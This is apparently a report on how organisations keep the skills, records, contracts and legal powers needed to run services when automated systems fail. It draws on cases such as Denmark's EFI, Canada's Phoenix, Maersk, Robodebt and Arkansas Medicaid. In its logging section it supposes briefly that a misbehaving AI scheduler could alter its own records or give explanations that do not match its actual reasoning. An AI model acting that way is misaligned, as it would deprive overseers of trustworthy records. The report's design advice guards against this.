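Practice takes time, so an organisation has to let some skills go. A skill is worth keeping if the fallback depends on it and people couldn't relearn it before serious harm occurred. The accountants could manage without the skills they had lost because tax reporting runs over months and consultants could fill the gap, whereas an operator watching a tank drain has only hours to act.

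Engineers must still know how to set the devices that balance a grid's frequency, but nobody needs to practise balancing it by hand. At the waterworks, operators should be able to estimate how long the tank will last, choose pumps, isolate a burst main and recognise a false sensor reading. They can probably stop planning around half-hourly electricity prices, since simple timers would capture part of the saving.

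At least two people should also understand the scheduler's work well enough to check its results and write the requirements for its replacement. This skill is easy to overlook because nobody uses it on an ordinary day. The Finnish company needed it most when choosing the new system, before anyone had to calculate anything by hand.

The pilot research suggests spending most of the practice time on diagnosis and decisions. Operators who spend a training day opening valves from a checklist would be practising what they are least likely to forget. A better exercise would give them a tank with a falling water level, two gauges that disagree and no instructions.

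### How many people, and how often

A post staffed day and night requires 168 hours of work a week. If each person works an average of 34 hours after holidays and sickness, filling it takes five people. Suppose the water utility normally has one operator on duty but needs two when it runs the pumps by hand, one in the control room and one at the pumping station. It then needs ten people who can do the work instead of five. Overtime could cover the gap for three days but not for the 90 days in the earlier example.

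The other five could be maintenance staff or former operators who now do other jobs, as long as they practise too. If one of the ten leaves each year and a replacement takes two years to train, the utility also needs two trainees at any time, so it should plan for twelve people. If it can't afford that, it should plan a simpler manual service that needs fewer people. In either case, relying on a single expert, as the Finnish company did, costs more in the end than it saves.

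How often operators need to practise depends on how fast they forget. Suppose they must stay above 90% of full skill and each session restores them completely. They would need to practise every five weeks at the forgetting rate that Park and colleagues fitted to colonoscopy, but only every four years at the rate for pilots. Published rates differ too much to set a schedule, so the utility has to measure how fast its own operators forget.

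The utility could estimate the forgetting rate with a simple test. It could score operators on a simulated pump failure, then test them on a different failure 13 weeks later, with no practice in between. If the average score falls from 100 to 94, the forgetting rate is about 0.005 a week, and skill will fall to 90% of its starting level after about 22 weeks. With only a dozen operators, this estimate will be rough, so it makes sense to practise somewhat more often than that and keep recording the scores. Each operator also needs a separate record, because the average can be good even if two of them couldn't handle a failure alone at night.

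The utility's fallback test days can serve as practice if operators plan the pumping by hand. Four test days a year, with three shifts a day and two people on each, make 24 places, or two for each of the twelve people. One turn every 26 weeks is not quite often enough in this example, so each person also needs a simulator session in between. The roster has to rotate, or the same day shift will get all the practice.

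Simulators are good for practicing responses to rare and dangerous faults, which nobody wants to create in a real water system. But if the supplier built the simulator from the scheduler's own model of the pipes, operators will learn the scheduler's mistakes. Replaying real incidents from the utility's logs is a useful way to check for this.

### Giving people real work

People can get some practice from ordinary work. In the Google DeepMind proposal *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest that a system that divides tasks between AI and people should occasionally give people tasks the AI would normally do, purely to maintain their skills. They accept that this is slightly inefficient. They also suggest asking experts to explain their judgments in writing, or to list in advance how a plan might fail, so that they stay mentally engaged.

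Tomašev and colleagues don't test this. In the Polish study, the doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused the drop, regular unaided work isn't enough, and people may also need feedback on how well they did it.

Doing real work by hand can also be expensive. If the water utility followed the 20% rule and ran without its scheduler one day in five, it would pay the extra £4,000 on 73 days a year, or £292,000 in total. In the earlier example, readiness was worth at most £186,000 a year, including the benefits to the public.

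A cheaper option is for operators to practise planning while the scheduler keeps running the pumps. Once a week, the operator could write a pumping plan for the night, with reasons, before seeing the scheduler's plan, and then compare the two. This would take perhaps half an hour of staff time. The comparison would also show which operators need help. Sometimes the operator's plan will be better, which may be an early sign of a fault.

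When people practise running the pumps themselves, they should usually start at a quiet time. US aviation regulators likewise recommend that pilots do more hand-flying when their workload is low. But operators who practise only at quiet times will be unprepared for a bad night, so they should practise the harder cases in the simulator.

### Training people who never did the work by hand

Rotation and refresher sessions can maintain a skill only in people who already have it. As experienced operators retire, more of their successors will have worked only with the scheduler. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI tends to take over the narrow, repetitive tasks on which beginners used to learn, which could leave an organisation without people experienced enough to oversee the AI.

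Working alongside an AI may not teach people much. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before the AI was introduced, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, the first and last rates were almost the same. Some of these doctors did very few examinations after the AI was removed, so a modest lasting benefit is still possible.

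The kind of help people get from AI also affects whether they keep their skills. Park and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than others in an exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such loss. The experiment was done in a school with a now outdated model, but the principle seems sound for operators too, since someone who only approves finished schedules gets no practice at making them.

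Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking what each junior can do and giving them tasks slightly beyond it. The AI would provide templates and other help, then gradually withdraw them. At the waterworks, a newcomer could plan the pumps by hand for the first three months, with an experienced operator checking each plan before anyone uses it. After that, an AI tutor could set problems from past incidents and give hints. Before working alone at night, the newcomer should run the pumps for a full shift with both the scheduler and the tutor switched off.

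The utility should start this while it still has people who ran the pumps before it installed the scheduler. They can tell a newcomer when a plan that looks sound would drain the wrong part of town. Once they have left, the utility will have to relearn this from old records, if it has kept them.

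## Keeping the records, software and contracts needed to run without the system

Even an operator who can still schedule the pumps by hand needs to know which pumps are running, how much water each district should get and where the valves are. Nobody needs to look this up while the automated scheduler works, so gaps in the records can last for years without causing trouble.

### What people need on the first day

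| What people need | Example at the waterworks | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| The current state | Tank levels, pumps in use, districts on low pressure | Only the supplier's service holds it, or each update overwrites the last |
| The rules, and the reasons for exceptions | Why pump 3 never runs before 6 a.m. | The model picked up the exception from old data, and the person who agreed to it has retired |
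| Maps and equipment settings | Pipe routes, valve positions, float switch levels | Only the supplier's software opens the files, or an engineer changed a setting on site and told nobody |
| Contacts | Contractors, the power company, the dialysis clinic | The list is in the email system, which has failed too |
| Tools that still start | A laptop, the pump-control software, passwords, keys | The licence has expired, or the software needs a server that no longer exists |

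In a benefits office, the current state is the list of households and what each one receives. In a supermarket chain, it is the stock in each shop and the deliveries on the road. How recent the copy must be depends on the time to harm. A benefits office could start from last month's payments, but yesterday's tank level is useless to a water operator. The water utility might copy its tank and pump readings to a separate computer every five minutes, update the maps and rules whenever they change, and print the contacts and main valve maps every quarter.

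Exceptions to normal operation are the easiest thing to lose when a system learns from past data. Suppose neighbours once complained about the noise of pump 3, so operators stopped using it at night. A scheduler trained on later data copies the habit, and nobody writes down the rule. When people take over, they see that pump 3 is idle and start it. This would only disturb the neighbours, but it could do much more harm if operators had been avoiding the pump because of a cracked valve. A one-line note with the rule, the reason, the person who decided and a review date would prevent both mistakes.

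### Denmark's debt collection system

Wrong records can be harder to recover from than missing ones. In 2005 Denmark's tax administration, SKAT, took over collecting all debts to the public sector. In September 2013 it began using EFI, conventional software that was supposed to collect the debts automatically. Two years later the government's lawyers concluded that EFI was collecting some debts unlawfully, and SKAT suspended all automatic collection, according to the Danish Ministry of Taxation's *SKAT ud af krisen* (2015), a rescue plan for the agency.

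The government decided to abandon EFI but couldn't switch it off at once. Other SKAT systems depended on it, and so did the staff who were collecting debts by hand in its place.

SKAT was also short of staff. It had hired very few people between 2005 and 2013, and many experienced employees had left. It had planned to cut another 315 full-time posts, but the government cancelled those cuts, which left about 1,200 posts for debt collection.

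These 1,200 people inherited 20.5 million claims. For 7.5 million of those claims, someone would have to check manually whether SKAT could still legally collect the money. At 15 minutes per check, this would take all 1,200 people about a year, during which they would collect nothing. The ministry expected to write off many claims instead.

The checks were necessary because the data was unreliable. A debt in Denmark expires after a certain time, and collecting it after that is unlawful. The *Overlay Report* (2015), a review of EFI and its sister system DMI by the consultancy Accenture, found that DMI stored expiry dates in at least two places and that the dates didn't always match. Some claims had no debtor linked to them. Nobody had written a complete description of what the system should do, so the reviewers couldn't establish how far it fell short.

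Many of the errors were older than EFI. SKAT knew before the launch that wrong expiry dates would move into the new system with the old data, but it had no plan for dealing with them, according to *Report on SKAT's management of arrears* (2014) by Rigsrevisionen, Denmark's national audit office. It also hadn't worked out how many people it would need to do by hand what EFI couldn't yet do. By September 2014, SKAT was assigning 80% of its collection staff to repairs. Accenture found that the last trial of the data transfer had covered only 49% of the data.

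The government lengthened the time to harm in an unusual way, by proposing a law to stop debts from expiring for three years. A parliament can often extend a legal deadline like this, whereas a water utility has no similar way to extend the time its tank provides.

The modernisation programme that included EFI had cost about DKK 1.5 billion by June 2014, almost three times the planned amount, according to Rigsrevisionen's *Report on SKAT’s (the Danish customs and tax administration) system modernization project* (2015). Rigsrevisionen also criticised SKAT for having no satisfactory disaster recovery plans for EFI. Denmark then spent about DKK 1.3 billion developing a replacement. In 2016 the tax minister demanded DKK 692 million from KMD, an EFI supplier, but accepted that SKAT was partly responsible, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Danish tax authority demands huge compensation figure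 from IT firm* (2016). DMI, which the government had meant to close along with EFI, still held citizens' debts in June 2025, according to the Danish Debt Collection Agency's *Mit gældsoverblik* (2025).

EFI never worked properly, so the case can't show what happens when an organisation loses a good system. It is also unclear how much of the unpaid debt EFI caused. The debt had reached DKK 74.2 billion, and Lauritzen and Monefeldt (2015) said in a reply to parliament that nobody could isolate EFI's effect. But an AI system would have the same problem with the data. Switching off the software doesn't correct the records, and an AI that read the wrong expiry date would recommend collecting the debt just as confidently as if the date were right.

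### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's government had better reason to trust its old payroll system, which had paid its employees for 40 years. In February and April 2016, it moved all 101 departments and agencies, with about 290,000 employees, to Phoenix, another non-AI system, customised from a commercial payroll package.

The government expected to save C$70 million a year, largely by employing fewer pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. It replaced about 1,200 adviser posts with 550 posts at a new pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). Many advisers didn't move, so much of the centre's staff was new to the job. By July 2015 each adviser there could handle about 150 employees' files, down from 184 before the move. Managers still expected them to handle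 400 once Phoenix was in use.

Phoenix lacked important functions when it started, including the ability to process retroactive pay. Managers had removed or postponed more than 100 functions to stay within budget, and had cancelled the only pilot. In April 2017, about 51% of employees had an error in their pay. By June, outstanding errors totalled more than C$520 million.

Before the launch, the consultancy Gartner advised the government to start with a few departments and run the old system alongside Phoenix. Running both systems and comparing their results is a recognised practice for replacing software, but the executives in charge went ahead without considering the advice. Their contingency plan was less than two weeks old at the launch, and nobody had tested it. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff solved the problem.

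To return to the old arrangement, the government would have needed the old software, people who could use it, and up-to-date data on every employee. Even with the software intact, the data would have become more out of date each month. If a tenth of employees had a change of post, hours or leave each month, the old system's records would be 29,000 changes behind after one month and 174,000 after six. Somebody would have to enter all of these before the system could pay people correctly.

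Recovery has been slow. The backlog of pay transactions has fallen by 412,000, or 65%, since its peak in January 2018, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026). This implies more than 200,000 were still outstanding ten years after the launch. In May 2025 the government confirmed that a product called Dayforce would replace Phoenix, this time in phases. The Treasury Board has recommended that the government stop reporting Phoenix's cost publicly, according to PSAC's *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*, a statement by a public-sector union. That would make it harder to estimate *B*, the cost of rebuilding, from real cases.

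Bad project management explains much of what went wrong, and buying AI doesn't make bad management any more likely. But the same order of events can occur with an AI system. An organisation that counts the savings from a new system as soon as the system starts running will let go of its experienced staff and old software when it is most likely to need them.

### Maersk and the last copy of a directory

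On 27 June 2017 the Danish shipping company Maersk lost its computer systems, which were conventional rather than AI, when a destructive program called NotPetya wiped computers across its network. NotPetya had spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software.

Maersk had backups of most of its servers but none of its domain controllers, the machines that hold the directory of users and computers and control who can log in to what. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the company had about 150 of these, and each copied its changes to the others so that every one served as a backup for the rest. This works well when one machine breaks, but NotPetya reached all of them except one in Ghana, which was offline because of a power cut. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and gave it to a colleague, who took it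 to England.

Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018. He also said that staff had worked by hand during that time, which limited the fall in volume to about 20%. The company's annual report put the cost at $250 million to $300 million. The cost would probably have been higher without the power cut in Ghana.

Live copies protect against broken hardware, but damage to the original can spread to them through the connection that keeps them up to date. Each item on the first-day list therefore needs at least one copy that is normally disconnected. The water utility could use two hard drives and swap them every week, so that one is always in a locked cabinet and the copy on it is never more than two weeks old.

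The company's login directory is also easy to overlook because it isn't part of the pumping system. If operators log in to the pump screens with their company accounts, an attack on the office network could lock them out of a fallback that otherwise works. A few local accounts, with the passwords in a sealed envelope at the pumping station, would solve this.

### A minimum log for an AI system

The expert who told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct an AI system's actions was describing poor record-keeping as well as opaque models. Dvorackova (2026) points out in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that AI behaviour is difficult to reproduce because it depends on data, configurations and policies, and on models that can give different answers to the same input. Running the model again next year may not show what it did last night, so the utility has to record each decision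 when it happens.

CISA's guidance asks for timestamps, inputs and outputs. For taking back control, a useful entry needs somewhat more:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and decision number | 14 March, 02:10, no. 48,211 |
| Who or what decided | The scheduler, under its own account |
| Inputs, exactly as received | Tank at 7,400 m³, forecast demand 1,900 m³ an hour, electricity £62 per MWh, pump 3 out of service |
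| Model version, settings and limits | Version 7.4, minimum volume 6,000 m³ |
| Output | Run pumps 1 and 2 at 60% |
| Human change, with a reason | At 02:14 the duty operator stopped pump 2, because a crew was repairing the main |
| What the equipment did | Pump 1 at 60%, pump 2 off |

The inputs matter because a sensible decision based on a faulty sensor looks like a bad one if the utility keeps only the output. The last row matters because a command doesn't prove that the pump responded. People are most likely to skip the reason for a human change, but that field is where the utility learns about exceptions nobody has written down. A sentence in the operator's own words is more useful than a menu in which most people choose "other".

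The local pump controller, not the AI, should write the log. If the AI misbehaves, the utility will need records that the AI could not have altered. An explanation written by the AI may also help, but it may not describe what produced the decision.

Storage is cheap for a system like this. At one decision every five minutes and 50 kilobytes per entry, a year's log takes up about 5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Storage costs more for an AI that reads long documents or personal files, because the utility has to store those too. Privacy law may also limit how long it can keep them. Keeping records also creates a security risk. CISA warns that diagrams, asset lists and descriptions of how equipment operates stay valuable to attackers for a long time. The utility should therefore encrypt the copy in the cabinet, with a key that the duty operator can reach at night.

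Even with a full log, engineers have to turn the entries into rules that people can follow, because nobody can learn to run a waterworks from 105,000 entries a year. One rule might be to run only one pump when electricity is expensive and the tank is more than two-thirds full. An AI could draft these rules from the log, and the engineers could test them by replaying old data. AI can also read old code and write the missing documentation far faster than people could when SKAT needed it in 2015, but it can't recover reasons that nobody recorded.

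### What to put in the contract

When the supplier holds the records or runs the software, the utility's access depends largely on the contract. The utility has the most bargaining power before it signs. CISA recommends several of the terms below but leaves the details to the buyer.

- The supplier exports the utility's data every week in an open format, such as plain tables with a description of each column. A right to the data at the end of the contract is worth little if the supplier goes bankrupt first.
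- The utility can switch off the AI features while the rest of the product keeps working. Otherwise, turning off the scheduler might also turn off the screens that show the tank levels.
- The product can run on site without the supplier's cloud. Some devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to function, so the utility should test this by unplugging the connection for a day.
- The supplier gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, and keeps the old version available for another 90. Urgent security fixes need a shorter period.
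- The supplier tells the utility if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- An independent agent holds a copy of the source code and releases it if the supplier closes or stops supporting the product. This arrangement is called escrow.

Escrow is less useful for AI than for older software because the code alone won't run the scheduler. The utility would also need the trained model, the programs that prepare its data, instructions for assembling everything and suitable computers. If the supplier built its product on another company's large model, it may have no right to deposit that model. Before the utility relies on the deposit, someone should try to build a working scheduler from it.

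The earlier cost formula can show what escrow is worth. Suppose a supplier's bankruptcy would leave the utility without a scheduler for 270 days, and a working deposit would reduce this to 90. At an extra cost of £4,000 a day, the deposit would save £720,000. If the chance of bankruptcy is 1% a year, the deposit is worth up to £7,200 a year. Escrow might cost a small utility more than this, and weekly exports might be the better purchase.

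European customers have some of these rights by law. The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers cloud services and other computing services used over a network. A customer moving to another supplier, or to its own computers, can't be made to give more than two months' notice. The supplier then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for the switch, including for transferring the data out.

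The Act helps most when a customer plans its departure. The notice period and the longest transition add up to nine months, which is too slow after a serious fault, and a right against a bankrupt supplier may be worthless. The supplier must hand over data that the customer put in or that the customer's use of the service generated, but not the supplier's trade secrets, so the customer probably won't get the trained model. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from some of the duties, including the ban on charges, and many AI systems for utilities may be among them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed looser rules for custom-made services under older contracts, so buyers should check the current text. A utility outside the EU has to negotiate equivalent terms itself.

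### Rebuilding one past day

An organisation can test its records without switching anything off. It picks a past day at random and asks two people to work out, from the records alone, who received what that day and why. They can't use the AI system, phone the supplier or ask the colleague who was on duty. They should work from the disconnected copy, on a computer with no network connection, so that the exercise also tests whether the files open and the tools start.

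At the waterworks, the two people would try to explain each of the day's 288 scheduling decisions. Suppose they can explain 258, or roughly 90%. Of the other 30, operators changed 20 without giving a reason, and 10 came from a model version that nobody recorded. This list of gaps is more useful than the percentage because each gap has an obvious fix. A benefits office could do the same with the payments to 50 households, and a warehouse with one night's orders.

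The pair should then try the harder task of planning the following day from the same records and comparing their plan with what happened. People can sometimes explain every past decision and still lack a fact they need for the next one, such as which pump was due for maintenance. The utility should also choose some difficult days, such as one with a burst main, because the records of ordinary days are likely to be tidier.

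Each test might cost £1,000 if it takes two people two days. It checks the records but not people's speed or skill, so a good score doesn't mean that anyone could run the pumps under pressure. But it would probably have found SKAT's mismatched expiry dates. It might also have helped in Canada. The Auditor General of Canada found that departments reported in January 2016, a month before Phoenix launched, that the data in their personnel systems didn't match the data in Phoenix. That left little time to fix it.

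### How long to keep the old system

An old system that still works is the most complete record of how an organisation used to run its service, and it can also be a fallback. Smith (2026), in *Canada's new $800M customs tool is so glitchy*, reports that two years after Canada's border agency launched a C$800 million online system for collecting duties, the system is so unreliable that staff are using the old tool. The agency therefore has a working fallback, although manual workarounds take up 92,000 hours a year, the equivalent of about 50 full-time employees.

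An old system needs licences, spare parts and people who remember how it works. Staff may have to enter everything twice to keep its data current. Suppliers also stop fixing security holes in old versions. Phoenix itself ran on a version of its software that the maker had planned to stop supporting in 2018, two years after the launch, and the government had to buy a one-year extension. CISA expects attacks that use AI to become more common, including attacks on existing systems, so an unsupported program on the network will probably get more dangerous each year.

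Suppose the water utility still has the rule-based scheduler it used before the AI. When the AI is unavailable, running on the old scheduler costs an extra £1,000 a day, compared with £4,000 without it. If there is a 5% chance each year of losing the AI for 90 days, and it also fails for three days every five years, the old scheduler saves about £15,300 a year on average. If its licence and upkeep cost £8,000 a year, it seems worth keeping. But if it also creates a 1% yearly chance of an attack that does £1 million of damage, the expected loss of £10,000 a year raises its total cost to £18,000, and the utility would do better to scrap it.

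Taking the old scheduler off the network could change the answer again. Operators could keep it on a laptop in a locked cupboard, type in the tank levels and electricity prices, and set the pumps themselves. This would be too slow for decisions every five minutes but fast enough for a plan every few hours. The laptop would still need a yearly check, because its battery could fail or its software licences could expire.

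The date for retiring an old system should depend on evidence, not on the project timetable. For a payroll, the condition might be that the old and new systems agree on nearly every payment for three months in a row, with an explanation for each difference. For the water scheduler, it might be a full year that includes a dry summer. Before scrapping the old system, the organisation should export its data and rules in open formats and rebuild a past day from the export, while it can still check the original for anything missing.

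## Taking back decisions about benefits and public budgets

Unlike a waterworks that takes back control of its pumps, a benefits office that takes back control of its decisions may also have to redo past ones. If its program applied an unlawful or mistaken rule, the office may owe a new decision to everyone the program assessed, and money to many of them. The office usually has time to plan because the harm isn't immediate, but a household that has lost its payment may be able to wait only days.

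Officials may also lack the legal power to decide differently from the program, or have too few staff to decide at all. Staff shortages and bad data made it harder for Denmark to take back control from EFI and for Canada to take it back from Phoenix. The lack of legal power is clearest in Arkansas and in Australian aged care. None of the four benefit systems described here used machine learning in the usual sense.

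### Arkansas's home-care hours

Medicaid is the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Its ARChoices programme in Arkansas pays for home care for people disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. Until 2013 a nurse visited, asked roughly 30 questions and decided how many hours of care the person would get, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide from the lawyers who later sued the state. From 2013 the nurse asked more than 280 questions but still decided the hours. In January 2016 the state kept the questions but gave the decision to a rule-based algorithm, which sorted each person into one of 23 groups and set their hours by group. Most people could then get fewer than 40 hours a week, whereas the maximum had been 48 or 56.

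Almost half of the people in the programme had their services cut, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Elder v. Gillespie* (8th Cir. 2022). Seven of them, facing cuts averaging 43%, sued in January 2017. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) upheld an order that protected them while the case went on. The algorithm continued to set everyone else's hours until 14 May 2018, when a county judge barred it across the state on procedural grounds. The public notice hadn't explained that the method of assessment was changing, as the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* acknowledges.

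Nurses had set the hours only two and a half years before the ruling, but a month after it, a federal official told Arkansas that the state couldn't go back to them. The federal agency in charge of Medicaid had approved no method other than the algorithm and would not approve one that relied on professional discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The federal government paid about 70% of the cost and could withhold that money. Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, disputed the official's position, saying that federal rules didn't require an algorithm and that the official had been answering a "very short and slanted" letter.

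Meanwhile, the state said it could not enrol new people or reassess the 8,800 already in the programme. By 11 June it had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 overdue annual assessments, nearly two months' worth. It was also waiting to hear whether it could keep providing care to the people with overdue assessments.

Arkansas had first tried to bring the algorithm back with an emergency rule. The judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in 2019. In a dissent reported by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Chief Justice Dan Kemp noted that the department hadn't shown it had asked the federal agency about other methods. An agency could raise that question much earlier by seeking approval for the algorithm and its fallback in the same application.

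In January 2019 the state switched to another algorithmic assessment tool. The new tool classified 30% of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Some people lost their care before anyone heard their appeal, which Medicaid rules forbid if they appeal in time. Three people who sued had gone without care for two or three months, which the state said was a mistake. The state settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix its appeals process.

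That sum covers only a small part of the losses from the episode. One of the three, Ginger Elder, argued in *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, that restoring her benefits did not make up for the care and treatment she had missed. An office can repay cash years later, but it can't go back and provide the help with washing and eating that someone needed at the time.

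### Michigan and Robodebt

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a rule-based system, in October 2013. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud that no employee had reviewed. Staff had the power to review these findings but weren't required to. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

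The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, while it faced a federal lawsuit, and then reviewed the old cases. By its own count in 2017, 85% of about 40,000 automatic findings were wrong. So were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which an employee had played some part. An employee who starts from the computer's accusation isn't making an independent decision. The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2022, when some people had waited nine years, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

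Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic to spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging gives A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. The government then demanded money back unless the person could prove they hadn't earned that income while on benefits, sometimes with payslips from years before.

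Officials could have asked employers for the real figures, as they often had before. In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard appeals began setting aside debts based on averaging, but each ruling cancelled only one person's debt. The government kept using the method until November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of this. It repaid that money with A$112 million in place of interest, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

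To reverse their decisions, Michigan reviewed its cases to find out which accusations were true, while Australia cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, including any that a proper check would have confirmed. This gave some Australians money they weren't entitled to, but it avoided hundreds of thousands of individual investigations. Australia could do this because all the debts shared one identifiable fault.

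### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Since 1 November 2025 Australia has used its Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much help older people get at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, and an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, by the national auditor (ANAO), calls the algorithm rules-based, and the government says it isn't AI. But one of the algorithm's three layers consists of regression equations, which are formulas that analysts fit to data. About 113,000 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025.

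In May 2025, official guidance still let assessors adjust the tool's result, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. Papers released by the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) show that from November, assessors could override the tool only to recommend short-term programmes or residential care. They could not move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support, because the new legal rules prescribe the criteria for each level. The software still has an override function, which prompts assessors for a reason, and the department monitors who uses it.

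Unlike the waterworks in earlier examples, which had the legal right to switch off its scheduler but couldn't afford to, these assessors have a working override that they have no right to use. An official told a Senate inquiry that the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Anything the assessor types in the free-text fields goes into the support plan but doesn't affect the funding level.

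Taylor Fry, a consultancy, had warned the department about this after reviewing data from a 2023 trial with 22,002 assessments. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period with no direct effect on funding. It also said that its opinion took into account that a person might still make the final decision, and that it hadn't examined whether the tool was good enough to use without that person.

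It is still unknown how often the tool is wrong. Officials told the same inquiry that the department had received about 800 requests for review since November, The Medical Republic reports. Reviewers had finished 181 of these and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. That percentage is weak evidence about the people who were still waiting for a review or had never asked for one. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests have risen nearly sixfold, but more requests don't necessarily mean more errors.

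The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He recommended a law allowing officials to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The investigation didn't test whether the results were clinically right.

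In late October 2026, assessors still had no power to override the funding level set by the tool. The opposition had introduced a bill in June to restore that power, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The government preferred narrower changes. It expected to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. In August it had also announced that assessors would be able to reopen an assessment and amend the answers, as The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports. Assessors who can change the answers but not the result have a reason to adjust the answers until the result looks right, which could make the records inaccurate.

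Nobody can estimate the cost of a reversal without knowing the error rate, but the process would be slow. Assessing someone with complex needs takes up to three hours, so reassessing 50,000 such people could take 150,000 hours.

A new legal power may not be enough either, unless the software changes with it. In 2022 a change in Australian law gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel jobseekers' payments, but nobody updated the software to include that step, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The system unlawfully cancelled 964 payments before July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025).

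### A language model that marked contracts for cancellation

A newer case did use modern AI. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that an engineer on DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used a language model to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. The model valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

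This system was advisory. People made the final decisions, and the department said its staff had reviewed the contracts. ProPublica could confirm only about two dozen cancellations from the list, and it isn't clear how much the model influenced them. But a cancelled contract is harder to restore than a cancelled payment. The supplier may have dismissed its staff or taken other work, and the government may have to hold a new tender.

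### Whether officials should have discretion

The Australian government has a serious argument for removing the override. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate that under the old system people with similar needs got very different amounts of help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 about 20–25% of the home-care packages that assessors approved were at level four, the highest, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. He also said some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds. Fixed rules are also quicker, and nobody can get a higher level by knowing the assessor.

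Some of this evidence has other explanations. People in one region may be frailer than people in another. The unspent money averaged about A$14,000 per person in a programme with no cap on how much people could carry forward, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*. Some people may have been saving for worse years or unable to find a carer.

A consistent rule can also be wrong, and it then harms everyone it fits, not only the people on one bad assessor's caseload. According to an article in Aged Care Insite, the tool combines 11 clinical tests, each with its own errors, and no studies show how well the results predict the services people later need.

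Whether an override helps depends on how many errors it corrects and how many it adds. Suppose a program gets 5,000 of 100,000 cases wrong, and assessors with an override correct 70% of those, or 3,500. They will also wrongly change some of the 95,000 correct results. The override reduces total errors if they wrongly change fewer than 3,500, or about 3.7% of the correct results. Australia has no figures for the errors corrected or the errors added, and officials couldn't even tell the Senate how often assessors had challenged a result.

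A restricted override would probably keep most of the consistency. The assessor would have to write down a reason, a colleague would have to agree to any large change, and the department would publish how often each office used the override. An office that raised 40% of its cases when its neighbours raised 5% would need to explain the difference.

### Reopening the decisions

When a court or an inquiry finds a program at fault, the office needs a procedure ready. The order of the steps matters because each one limits the harm that can build up during the next.

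1. Stop new decisions, including those already in the queue. The Arkansas plaintiffs alleged that the state's computers would cut a person's benefits within ten days of a notice, whether or not the person had appealed. Switching off the assessment program would leave such cuts, and any debt collection, still running.
2. Protect people with an interim rule, so that they have something to live on while they wait.
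3. Sort the cases by harm. People who lost all their support come first, then those who are still repaying a disputed debt, then those with smaller cuts. Sorting by complaint would miss people who never understood the letter.
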